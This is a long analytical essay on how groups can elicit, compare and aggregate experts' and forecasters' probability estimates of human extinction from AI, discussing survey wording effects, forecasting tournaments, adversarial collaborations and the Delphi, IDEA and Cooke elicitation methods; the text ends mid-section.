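The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, shows how the rule can work without anyone adopting an extreme figure. He doesn't know how worried he ought to be, but he agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. The stakes were high and he couldn't settle the question himself, which was reason enough for him. He notes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would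 save over eight million lives in expectation.

This calculation depends on P(doom), though it may not seem to, because no project can remove more risk than there is. At LeCun's estimate of 0.01%, eliminating the entire risk would save 800,000 lives in expectation, a tenth of the number calculated for the mathematicians. A group can therefore agree to study the question without settling on an estimate, but it needs one to decide how much a particular measure is worth.

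### What numbers add to words

People who describe risk in words rather than numbers may not notice whether they agree. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, want policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", which could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion.

Stating estimates as numbers also helps people catch their own mistakes. Suppose a panel member puts extinction by 2100 at one in a million. She thinks there is a 1% chance that AI-assisted hackers will shut a country's banks for a week before then, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. These figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of the attack times a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it is one in 100,000, ten times her overall estimate. If she had said only that extinction was extremely unlikely and that a big attack would worry her somewhat more, neither she nor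 anyone else could have found the contradiction.

Liron Shapira, who asks guests for their P(doom) on his show *Doom Debates*, makes a modest claim for the question. He thinks that the answer may yield only about one bit of useful information, namely whether someone falls between 10% and 90% or is very confident one way or the other. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More than a third of his guests, he says, fall outside the range. If exactly a third did, the information would be

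−(1/3) log₂(1/3) − (2/3) log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.92 bits

so "about one bit" is right. But it isn't quite the bit that a group needs. Shapira's example is a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, who gave more than 90%, and the policy writer Dean Ball, who gave less than 0.1%. He thinks the two figures explain most of their disagreement about policy. Both figures are outside the range, so his question would put the two men in the same class. A group also has to ask which end someone is at.

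People debating extreme estimates also have to ask what the estimates mean. Prakash Narayanan, a podcast host and former investment banker (not Arvind Narayanan, the critic of such estimates), told Shapira in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that his P(doom) by 2050 was "literally zero". He also gave a 5% chance that by 2050 people will have discarded every human body for a silicon substrate, which many people would call doom. Shapira places the zero outside what he calls the sane zone, but at least part of their disagreement is about the definition of doom, and this came out only because Shapira kept asking questions after he had the number.

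A group that excludes outliers may exclude whoever is right. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 at 2.3%. Someone who said 60% would have looked like a crank, but AI did reach gold level by then. Outliers are also often wrong. The data journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) points out in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have been wrong every time. These examples don't show a group which of its own outliers to believe, but they do suggest that it should hear outliers out before deciding how much weight to give them.

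### Guesses that sound like measurements

Shendruk mainly objects that P(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign", and that a well-known expert's figure is supported only by the expert's reputation. She makes the same mistake as the Los Angeles Times, presenting Hubinger's ten-year figure as an estimate for 2030 a few paragraphs after quoting his post.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same problem in government. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Their example is Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower, or around 0.015%. If Khan had called herself an optimist without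 giving a number, this difference would presumably have gone unnoticed.

Their more serious argument is that a state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts what people may do because a forecaster said 10% has to be able to explain the 10%, and the explanation has to come from the forecaster. A bookmaker's odds need no such explanation because nobody has to accept them. An explanation matters most when a policy's burdens are heavy and fall unevenly. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for instance, would fall on the people and companies that benefit from open models, and they could fairly ask why they should make the sacrifice.

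This is a good argument about coercion by the state, but it applies to little else. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts of extinction from AI as an academic exercise or as an aid to private decisions. An agency that wants to ban something has to meet their standard, but a research community planning its next projects or an editorial board choosing what to cover does not.

The state's need to justify coercion can also support restricting AI. Someone who builds a machine that might kill everyone also imposes a risk on other people, who could reasonably reject the belief that it is safe. Price adds that officials often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a decision. The need to justify coercion therefore doesn't settle whether the government should restrict AI, but it does rule out citing a figure such as 95% or one in a million as a reason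 by itself.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Suppose a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill a thousand people by magic if you refuse. You don't believe him, so he raises the number to a trillion. If you decide by multiplying the loss by its probability, and your probability doesn't fall as fast as his threat grows, you eventually have to hand over the wallet. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God is. The worry is that AI risk works the same way, so anyone who can describe a bad enough outcome can dictate policy.

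Price calls this a reasonable objection but thinks it doesn't apply, since the claimed probabilities of AI catastrophe are far from tiny. That is a fair answer to anyone who already accepts 5%, but it won't persuade LeCun, or someone who thinks all the published figures are guesses. They can reject those figures, just as the mugger's victim can reject the mugger's own estimate of how likely the magic is.

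How much the objection matters depends on what the group counts as the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned about people who count every life, physical or simulated, that extinction would prevent. Suppose a group counted this way and arrived at 10³⁰ future lives. A one-in-a-million risk would then mean an expected loss of 10²⁴ lives, and a 95% risk about 10³⁰. Either loss would outweigh anything else a government could spend money on, so the group would do the same thing at both estimates and would not need to ask for them.

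The expected-value calculation would also have to include the chance that restricting AI causes extinction, for example by leaving people without the tools to stop some other catastrophe. Multiplying that chance by 10³⁰ also gives an enormous expected loss. The decision would then depend on which of two very small probabilities was larger, and nobody can estimate them precisely enough to tell.

If the group counts only people now alive, it can weigh the expected loss against other dangers. The probability then matters again, because a 1% risk is ten thousand times worse than a one-in-a-million risk. Narayanan and Kapoor write that even without counting future generations, a 1% risk would justify spending orders of magnitude more on prevention and considering measures as drastic as stopping AI development. This is why they think it so important that nobody can back up the 1% estimate.

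Their October 2026 follow-up, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, makes it clearer that they don't object to expected-value reasoning in general. They accept its use for biological risks, and they credit the AI safety and effective altruism movements with pointing out how little governments invest in protecting against catastrophes. In 2019, a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries one or two dollars per person per year. Most governments didn't prepare, and even after Covid they funded only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to show that the world neglects real risks. It also suggests that a well-supported number isn't enough to make governments act, so an extreme and unsupported one may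 not be enough either.

### Who has to prove what

Price places the burden of proof on people who want to dismiss the risk. He argues that wrongly dismissing a catastrophe is so harmful that even experts in the field need to be very certain before they do so. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden on people who want to restrict AI. They mention in a footnote that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but set those reasons aside because advocates of restrictions rely on high estimates and so have to justify them.

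Both sides are applying a rule already used outside AI, that the worse mistake determines who has to prove what. Price takes two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room admits many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is so harmful. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

A simple formula covers both examples. Let p be the probability of the bad event, M the cost of failing to act when it is coming, and F the cost of acting when it isn't. If acting would fully prevent the event, then acting is better on average when

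p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p / (1 − p) > F / M

The left side is the odds, so the odds must be greater than the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the odds of guilt are above 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. If missing a heart attack is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary admission, a hospital should admit anyone whose odds of having one are above 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%.

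Price focuses on M, which for AI is eight billion deaths, so almost any probability is enough to justify action. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on F, which for them includes lost freedom, but F depends on the proposal. A rule that AI companies must report dangerous incidents does little harm if the danger turns out to be imaginary. A worldwide halt could do a great deal of harm, perhaps including the loss of medicines that AI would have helped to find. The burden of proof should therefore depend on what is proposed, not on who proposes it or what they believe. Someone who puts the risk at 5% may have to prove very little to justify a reporting rule, and much more to justify a halt.

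The formula becomes harder to use if a policy can itself cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. F would then include some chance of extinction too, which Price's rule gives a reason to take seriously. But a reader who commented on the essay asked how they could be so confident of this if forecasts about AI extinction are as unreliable as they claim. The reader agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but wanted them to do some good if it is high too. That seems right, and it would stop either end of the range of estimates from deciding policy alone.

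Price's version needs a limit too. Someone who says 1% hasn't dismissed the risk, so Price can't fairly demand near-certainty from everyone whose estimate is lower than the alarming ones. He can demand it from people such as LeCun and Prakash Narayanan, who think the risk is low enough to ignore. Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor accept that low estimates would need the same scrutiny if anyone used them to justify restrictive policies, though they imagine this only in "some strange future world". That world needn't be very strange, since a national government would be using low estimates this way if it forbade its states to regulate AI because the risk was negligible.

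### Rewards for exaggeration

If listeners discount extreme figures, speakers have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose someone believes the risk is 10% and knows that her audience halves worried people's estimates. She can get them to 10% by saying 20%. Once they realise this and start dividing by four, she has to say 40%. A sceptic whose audience adjusts his estimates upwards has the same reason to say one in a million when he believes one in a thousand.

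A panel that averages its members' estimates can create an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose two members say 1% and 3%, and a third believes 20%. Her honest answer gives an average of 8%, but she can raise it to 20% by answering 56%. A member with a very low estimate can barely change the average by exaggerating. If the others say 10% and 20% and he believes 0.1%, his honest answer gives an average of 10.03%, and answering zero only lowers it to 10%.

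Suppose the panel uses the geometric mean, multiplying the three figures and taking the cube root. If one member gives his honest estimate of 0.1%, the result is about 2.7%. If he says one in a billion instead, it falls to about 0.027%. Exaggerated low figures therefore distort a geometric mean the most, whereas a plain average is more sensitive to exaggerated high ones. A group that plans to combine its members' figures should know which kind of exaggeration affects its method more before anyone answers.

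These incentives aren't evidence that anyone has exaggerated, and some people may understate the risk instead. Coxon claims that AI executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private, International Business Times reports. If he is right, their public figures may be too low.

Group loyalty can have similar effects. Narayanan and Kapoor write that claiming a high P(doom) seems to have become a way for people in AI safety to show their commitment to the cause. Some people who share the worry agree, and complain that newcomers feel pressure to raise their estimates. People who want AI to develop faster can presumably show their loyalty with a figure near zero. The figures may still be right, because people who join a group for good reasons also tend to agree with one another. But ten similar estimates from one close-knit group count for less than ten from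 people who have never met.

### Objections from people who are worried

Yudkowsky, whose own figure is above 95%, wishes people would stop exchanging P(doom) figures. In 2008 he was already advising against turning gut feelings into numerical probabilities, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor say from the other side of the debate. He suggests asking instead what the minimum necessary and sufficient policy to prevent extinction would be.

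People who say what policy would prevent extinction have to reveal how they think the danger works. Someone who proposes better testing at AI companies sees the danger differently from someone who proposes a worldwide halt. But their answers still depend on probabilities. No policy prevents extinction for certain, so "prevent" has to mean bringing the risk below some level, and two people who silently choose 50% and 1% will recommend very different policies for that reason alone. The question also doesn't specify who would adopt the policy, and a treaty, a national law and a company's rules can do different things.

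Others who take the risk seriously complain that people focus on the number and neglect the reasons behind it. Suppose one member of a panel has just gone from 98% to 80% because of a promising experiment, and another has been at 2% for years. The first member's odds have fallen from 49:1 to 4:1, a factor of about 12, so she considers the experiment strong reassuring evidence, even though she still sounds much more alarmed than the second. The panel would learn more by asking about the experiment than by comparing 80% with 2%.

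Another worry is that P(doom) encourages fatalism. A single number makes extinction sound like something outside human control, when it depends partly on what people decide to do. A minister who announces that rival countries probably won't slow down may convince them that she doesn't intend to slow down either. It helps that the group's written claim already states the policy it assumes. Asking people to estimate the risk again under a different policy would show how much they think the choice matters.

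The economist Noah Smith objects on tactical grounds. He is not hostile to the subject, since he has raised his own estimate of the risk tenfold from 0.1%. But he told Shapira, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, that Shapira and Yudkowsky have achieved nothing in policy because they talk to officials the way they would talk to LessWrong readers. The response to Coxon's and Hubinger's posts is some evidence that blunt warnings can work, since the Los Angeles Times reported that policymakers from Washington to Sacramento were racing to impose new guardrails. But Coxon gave no probability, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from Hubinger's 10%.

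### Attention to present harms

Shendruk also argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm that AI already does. She cites the AI Incident Database, which lists more than 1,600 incidents, including a self-driving car that hit a child and a scam that used deepfakes of Canada's prime minister to cheat an 86-year-old woman out of nearly a million dollars. If talk of extinction does have this effect, a group has a reason to avoid drawing attention to extremely high estimates, whether or not they are correct.

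Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

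| What participants rated | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

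Most of the effects on immediate harms are positive, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, when people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less. After a correction for testing many hypotheses at once, only the rise of 0.18 remained statistically significant, though the fall in May narrowly missed the usual threshold (P = 0.051, against 0.05). The May result is the best evidence for distraction in the three studies, but it didn't reappear in the larger sample in June. Participants in June also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

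So reading about extinction probably doesn't make people care much less about present harms, at least straight away. The experiments compared different kinds of story, but not the same story with and without a probability. Participants could also rate both dangers as serious without giving anything up, whereas parliaments have limited time and funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

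There is more argument than evidence about whether discussing extinction distracts institutions from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that the distraction claim depends on several causal steps, each doubtful. One is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased investment, which then made people worry more about extinction. But the paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from present harms. A panel or agency could fairly easily check for distraction in its own work by recording how much meeting time and money it gives to present harms before and after it takes up extinction.

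Extinction may not be a good opening message even for campaigns that want to involve the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages with 1,063 respondents and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group, while threats to jobs and children had the most. Its possible explanations include that people avoid thinking about death and see no link between extinction and their own lives. That was a year before Coxon resigned, and the public may react differently now. A message can also be true without mobilising people, so the result matters more to a campaign than to a panel trying to estimate the risk.

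### Giving both ends the same standing

Most groups should hear out people whose estimates are extreme, whether high or low. But an agency should not restrict AI because someone puts the risk at 95%, or refuse to investigate because someone puts it at 0.01%, until it has reasons it could give to the people who would be harmed if it were wrong.

In a meeting, people who hold extreme estimates can start with the written claim and say which part of it they think is nearly certain or nearly impossible. Yampolskiy might have to explain why nobody could control a superintelligent AI. Prakash Narayanan might have to explain how a market in which somebody has to pay for every data centre would keep any single AI from taking over. The other members can examine those arguments even though they can't test a figure of 99.99% or zero. The group should then ask both men what could happen in the next few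 years that would change their figures, and by how much.

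## Collecting estimates without distorting them

Once a group has agreed to hear from both ends of the range, how it asks members for their estimates can change the answers more than months of argument do.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

As a comparison for its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 912 college graduates online and asked them to estimate, in percentages, how likely various catastrophes were. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction by AI, both between those of the superforecasters and the experts. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger says he first wondered whether the institute had learned anything by asking specialists.

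The institute then surveyed the same people again using a different form. It first showed them ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI.

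The first figure fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. Although nobody had given these people a new argument about AI, their median fell from close to the AI experts' figure to about 1/3,000 of LeCun's upper limit of 0.01%.

We can't tell why from the survey, because the institute changed the response format and added the examples at the same time. A percentage box suggests a whole number between 1 and 99, while "1 in X" reminds people of lotteries. But the examples could have had the same effect on their own, by teaching people what small probabilities look like or by suggesting an answer. Both new medians are within a factor of three of the newborn's chance of becoming president. Respondents were also answering for the second time, and some may have taken the repeat as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

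An experiment could separate the effects of the two changes by randomly assigning new respondents to four forms: percentages or "1 in X", each with and without the examples. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* proposed something similar, but disagreed about which change would matter more. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment. The institute removed the rarest examples in a later survey, and several people chose the lowest number still on the list. That suggests the examples account for at least part of the effect. Karger isn't sure whether those people were badly calibrated or just meant "very unlikely".

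The lower figures are too low to treat as a correction. Extinction from any cause includes natural disasters such as asteroids, for which there are real data. The tournament's experts and superforecasters almost agreed on the risk from natural disasters, at about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, by 2100. That is 600 times the public's second estimate for all causes together. So neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million is a good measure of what the public believes.

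An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that even a smaller effect, such as estimates falling by a factor of 1,000 or 10,000, would transform the debate. By 2024 the institute had not tried the second form on either group.

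Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible but tend to give it too much weight once asked to think about it. The institute planned to test comparisons, such as asking whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. In 2024 Karger described an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that used rare events with known frequencies, and said that some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers. The experiment had forecasts from only a few hundred people at that point, and the institute doesn't seem to have published the results. For now, a group has no good reason to trust one format over the other.

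### Wording in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts used three versions of its question about extinction or severe disempowerment in the October 2023 survey and assigned them to researchers at random. Grace and colleagues report these results:

| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
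| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The answers to the first and last versions can't all be right. A catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI advances, so the last version can't describe the more likely outcome, yet its median answer was twice as high. Naming a particular cause probably makes it easier to imagine. But the doubling overstates the effect, because many people answer with round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The means differ by only about a fifth.

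Wording had a larger effect on dates. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. When it asked about every occupation, the date was 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because an occupation is made of tasks.

### Who answers

About one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its December 2024 round replied. Nobody knows what the rest think, but analysts can work out how unrepresentative the replies would have to be to mislead.

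A quarter of those who replied gave 1% or less. Suppose researchers who gave more than 1% were three times as likely to reply, at about 15% against 5%. The two groups would then be equally large among everyone contacted, and the true median would be about 1% instead of 10%. If researchers with estimates below 25% were instead three times as likely to reply as the rest, the true median would be about 25%. A threefold difference would be large, but it isn't absurd in a survey that nine people in ten didn't answer.

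The same problem is worse in panels because they take more of the participants' time. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement points out that 51% of the tournament's experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The reader guesses that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, since spending months debating the end of the world with strangers is a more unusual choice for an academic than for a habitual forecaster. The reader suggests testing this guess with a personality questionnaire.

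About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that treats preventing extinction as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This may have raised the experts' estimates for AI, but it can't fully explain their pessimism. Ord is influential in that movement, yet the tournament's nuclear experts gave a median of 0.5% for extinction by nuclear war, five times his estimate for any existential catastrophe from nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Perhaps some of the disagreement about AI is about how fragile the world is. If so, choosing a group's members by their field may unintentionally select for a general outlook.

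### Four months of argument

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned shortly before the tournament that slow feedback makes ordinary forecasting contests a poor fit for the subject, so the tournament also rewarded people for explaining themselves. It had four stages:

1. Participants gave their estimates privately, before seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their estimates.
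3. The organisers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other, and asked for revisions again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made its last changes.

Participants gave reasons at every stage, writing more than five million words in all. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes.

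The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the ratio between the groups' odds fell only from about 13 to 8, which closes less than a fifth of the distance on a logarithmic scale. Because both medians fell, the superforecasters moved away from the experts' initial estimate. Karger mentions news about AI safety during those months as another possible cause of the declines. The experts' median could also have fallen without anyone changing their mind, if the experts who dropped out were more worried than those who stayed.

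Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side changed the other's views much. They would find this puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if participants had looked for evidence that confirmed their views, knowing that no result would embarrass them for decades. In support of the second explanation, they note that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

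The first of these facts has an innocent explanation. Someone who expects explosive AI progress, but not soon, would make ordinary short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones. The second is harder to explain away. Sceptics also gave some odd answers. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* notes that most of the answers of exactly zero came from superforecasters, and supposes that they meant "astronomically low", which a better form would have let them say.

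The background reading may have affected the answers as well. It listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, of which four were 5% and none was above 10%. One participant, who had answered 22%, suspected that others saw 10% as the doomer opinion and didn't want to sound crazier than that. A list like this can raise a panel's low estimates and lower its high ones before any discussion begins.

Participants' accounts suggest that the format made persuasion difficult. One, whose teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, waited more than a week for most replies and by then had forgotten the details. Another couldn't remember ever changing their mind in a written comment thread and wanted to set up calls. The content of the arguments mattered too. Karger recalls a fruitless exchange in which an expert based a forecast on Ord's book and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion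 wasn't evidence. Forecasters did sometimes change their forecasts when somebody pointed out a fact they had overlooked.

### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute answered some of these complaints in April and May 2023 with the smaller project involving 22 people, half worried and half sceptical. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must first show they can state each other's views fairly and then look for evidence that would change their minds. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The worried participants were found through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and a wider search for AI safety researchers.

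Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions due to be answered by 2030 that might change the participants' estimates of the long-run risk. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of these and careful ones on four.

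The sceptics argued that extinction by 2100 would require many separate things to go wrong, and that killing everyone is hard even for something that can kill a great many people. They gave little weight to long chains of theory without real examples. The worried group replied that survival also requires many things to go right, that nobody knows how to make a very capable AI want what people want, and that the companies building it have reasons to hurry. The sceptics' arguments started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group's from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

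By the end, the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after GPT-4 came out, rather than to the sceptics' arguments. A fourth had moved some probability to AI taking over without destroying humanity, which was outside the scope of the question. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs.

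The lowest estimate among the sceptics rose from one in a billion to one in a million, a thousandfold change that barely affects the median. The rise may reflect a correction rather than a change of mind, because one sceptic raised their figure only to fix a typing error.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the two sides still disagreed. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The design was a little uneven, because the organisers gave the sceptics extra reading on the case for worry, as well as question sessions with specialists in AI risk. This should have made the sceptics more likely to change their views, but they barely did. The project also left out people with middling views, who might be easier to persuade.

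Small shifts in belief are common when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had tried adversarial collaboration in their own fields. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

Changing the question narrowed the gap between the two groups more than eight weeks of discussion did. Their odds of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of about 330 at the start and 210 at the end. When the organisers asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%, so the odds differed by a factor of about 47.

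### A procedure for a small group

A group collecting estimates should choose a panel with differing views, including people with high estimates, people with low ones, and some who have never taken a position. It should record who declined and who dropped out. The panel's median will mean very little, because whoever picked the members largely determined it. A panel with half its members above 10% and half below 1% is useful for finding out why people disagree, but not for measuring how common each view is.

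Members should give their first estimates privately, in writing, before they see anyone else's. The background reading should contain arguments and evidence for both sides but no earlier estimates. Most people who follow the subject will have seen some anyway, so the form could ask which figures they remember.

Respondents should answer every question both as a percentage and as odds, on different days and in random order. The "1 in X" format is awkward for people at the high end, since someone who believes 95% would have to write "1 in 1.05". Letting people state odds in either direction is fairer, because they can then write 19 to 1 for the catastrophe as easily as 999,999 to 1 against it. Any examples on the form should range from nearly impossible to nearly certain.

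If a member writes 2% one day and one in a million the next, averaging the two would give a number she has never believed. The organiser should instead show her both estimates, ask which she would keep and why, and record both if she can't choose.

Other contradictions are easy to catch before the discussion. Some tournament participants gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. A reader of Morris's post suggests telling people what their answers imply. For example, someone who gives 1% to extinction by any disease and 0.8% to extinction by a natural pandemic would be told that this makes natural pandemics 80% of the disease risk, and could then change either figure. The same reader suggests asking for the order of magnitude first and then narrowing it down.

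Another reader of the post suggests asking about several levels of severity. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if about 5,000 people were left, so 99.99994% of the population would have to die. The reader suspects that many forecasters imagined losses of 99% or 99.99%, which are presumably more likely. Separate questions about the deaths of 10%, 60%, 99% and all of humanity would show what forecasters have in mind.

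Each estimate needs a written reason that cites part of the group's written claim and a fact or argument that bears on it, because "Ord says 10%" gives the others nothing to examine. The organiser should circulate these reasons without names or numbers, so that members read the arguments before they know whose figure is unusual. Members from opposite ends of the range can then talk in pairs, each summarising the other's view until the other accepts the summary.

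Participants then give a second round of estimates in private. Anyone who changes an estimate should say whether the cause was an argument, an outside event, a correction or a new reading of the question. Rosenberg and colleagues could tell persuasion from news only because they asked people for their reasons. They also found that one of the things most likely to change people's estimates in either group was learning that their own peers had changed theirs, which is another reason to keep the second round private. The group should keep both sets of answers and shouldn't press for agreement.

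### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Panel members answer anonymously, a coordinator sends back a summary of the answers and reasons, and everyone answers again, sometimes for several rounds. Anonymity is the method's most useful feature because it lets a junior analyst contradict a Nobel laureate without being identified.

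Its weakness is that people may move towards the median just because it is the median. Suppose five members answer 0.01%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 60%. After learning that the median is 3%, the lowest and highest might move to 1% and 20%. The ratio of the highest odds to the lowest would then fall from 15,000 to 25, although nobody had learned anything about AI. Members should therefore see each other's reasons before they see the figures.

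In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), group members talk to each other between two rounds of private estimates. They share evidence and clear up different readings of the question, but don't have to agree. Each person gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, and then a best guess, so that they consider both directions before settling on a number. A form that asked only for a best guess would record the same 5% for a member who could accept anything from 0.1% to 30% and for one who would accept only 4% to 6%, though their views are very different.

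Roger Cooke's method, often called the classical model, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organiser knows and the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives the three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall in the bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

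Call these expected shares p and the shares that actually occur s. The mismatch is

D = Σ s ln(s/p)

summed over the four bands. With N questions, the calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck, which is roughly the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2ND. Cooke multiplies it by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration is too poor.

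Suppose there are ten test questions. For one expert, five true answers fall in each of the two middle bands and none fall outside them, so D is 0.105 and the calibration score is about 0.55. For a second, overconfident expert, two fall in each middle band and three in each outer band, so D is 0.751 and the score is about 0.0018. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets about 300 times as much weight as the second.

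Cooke's test works well when the test questions resemble the real one. An expert who judges the strength of known dams accurately can probably judge a new one. For extinction, though, the test has the same limits as any other track record. Skill on questions with known answers may not transfer, and ten such questions can't show whether someone can tell 1% from one in a million. Even within world politics, skill doesn't carry over reliably from one topic to another. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) studied forecasts of up to 25 years ahead and found that specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on every topic.

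A group can still use Cooke's test to show members how overconfident they are, or to weight their forecasts of AI capabilities over the next few years. It shouldn't use the weights to average their estimates of extinction risk. If one of the two experts above put that risk at 25% and the other at 0.1%, the weighted average would be 24.9% or 0.18%, depending on which had the better test score.

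## Judging which estimates are defensible

After two rounds of private answers, a group might have estimates ranging from one in a million to 99%, with a written reason for each but no outcomes to check them against. Specialists who estimate earthquake risks for nuclear power stations have faced a milder version of this problem for decades.

### How earthquake specialists do it

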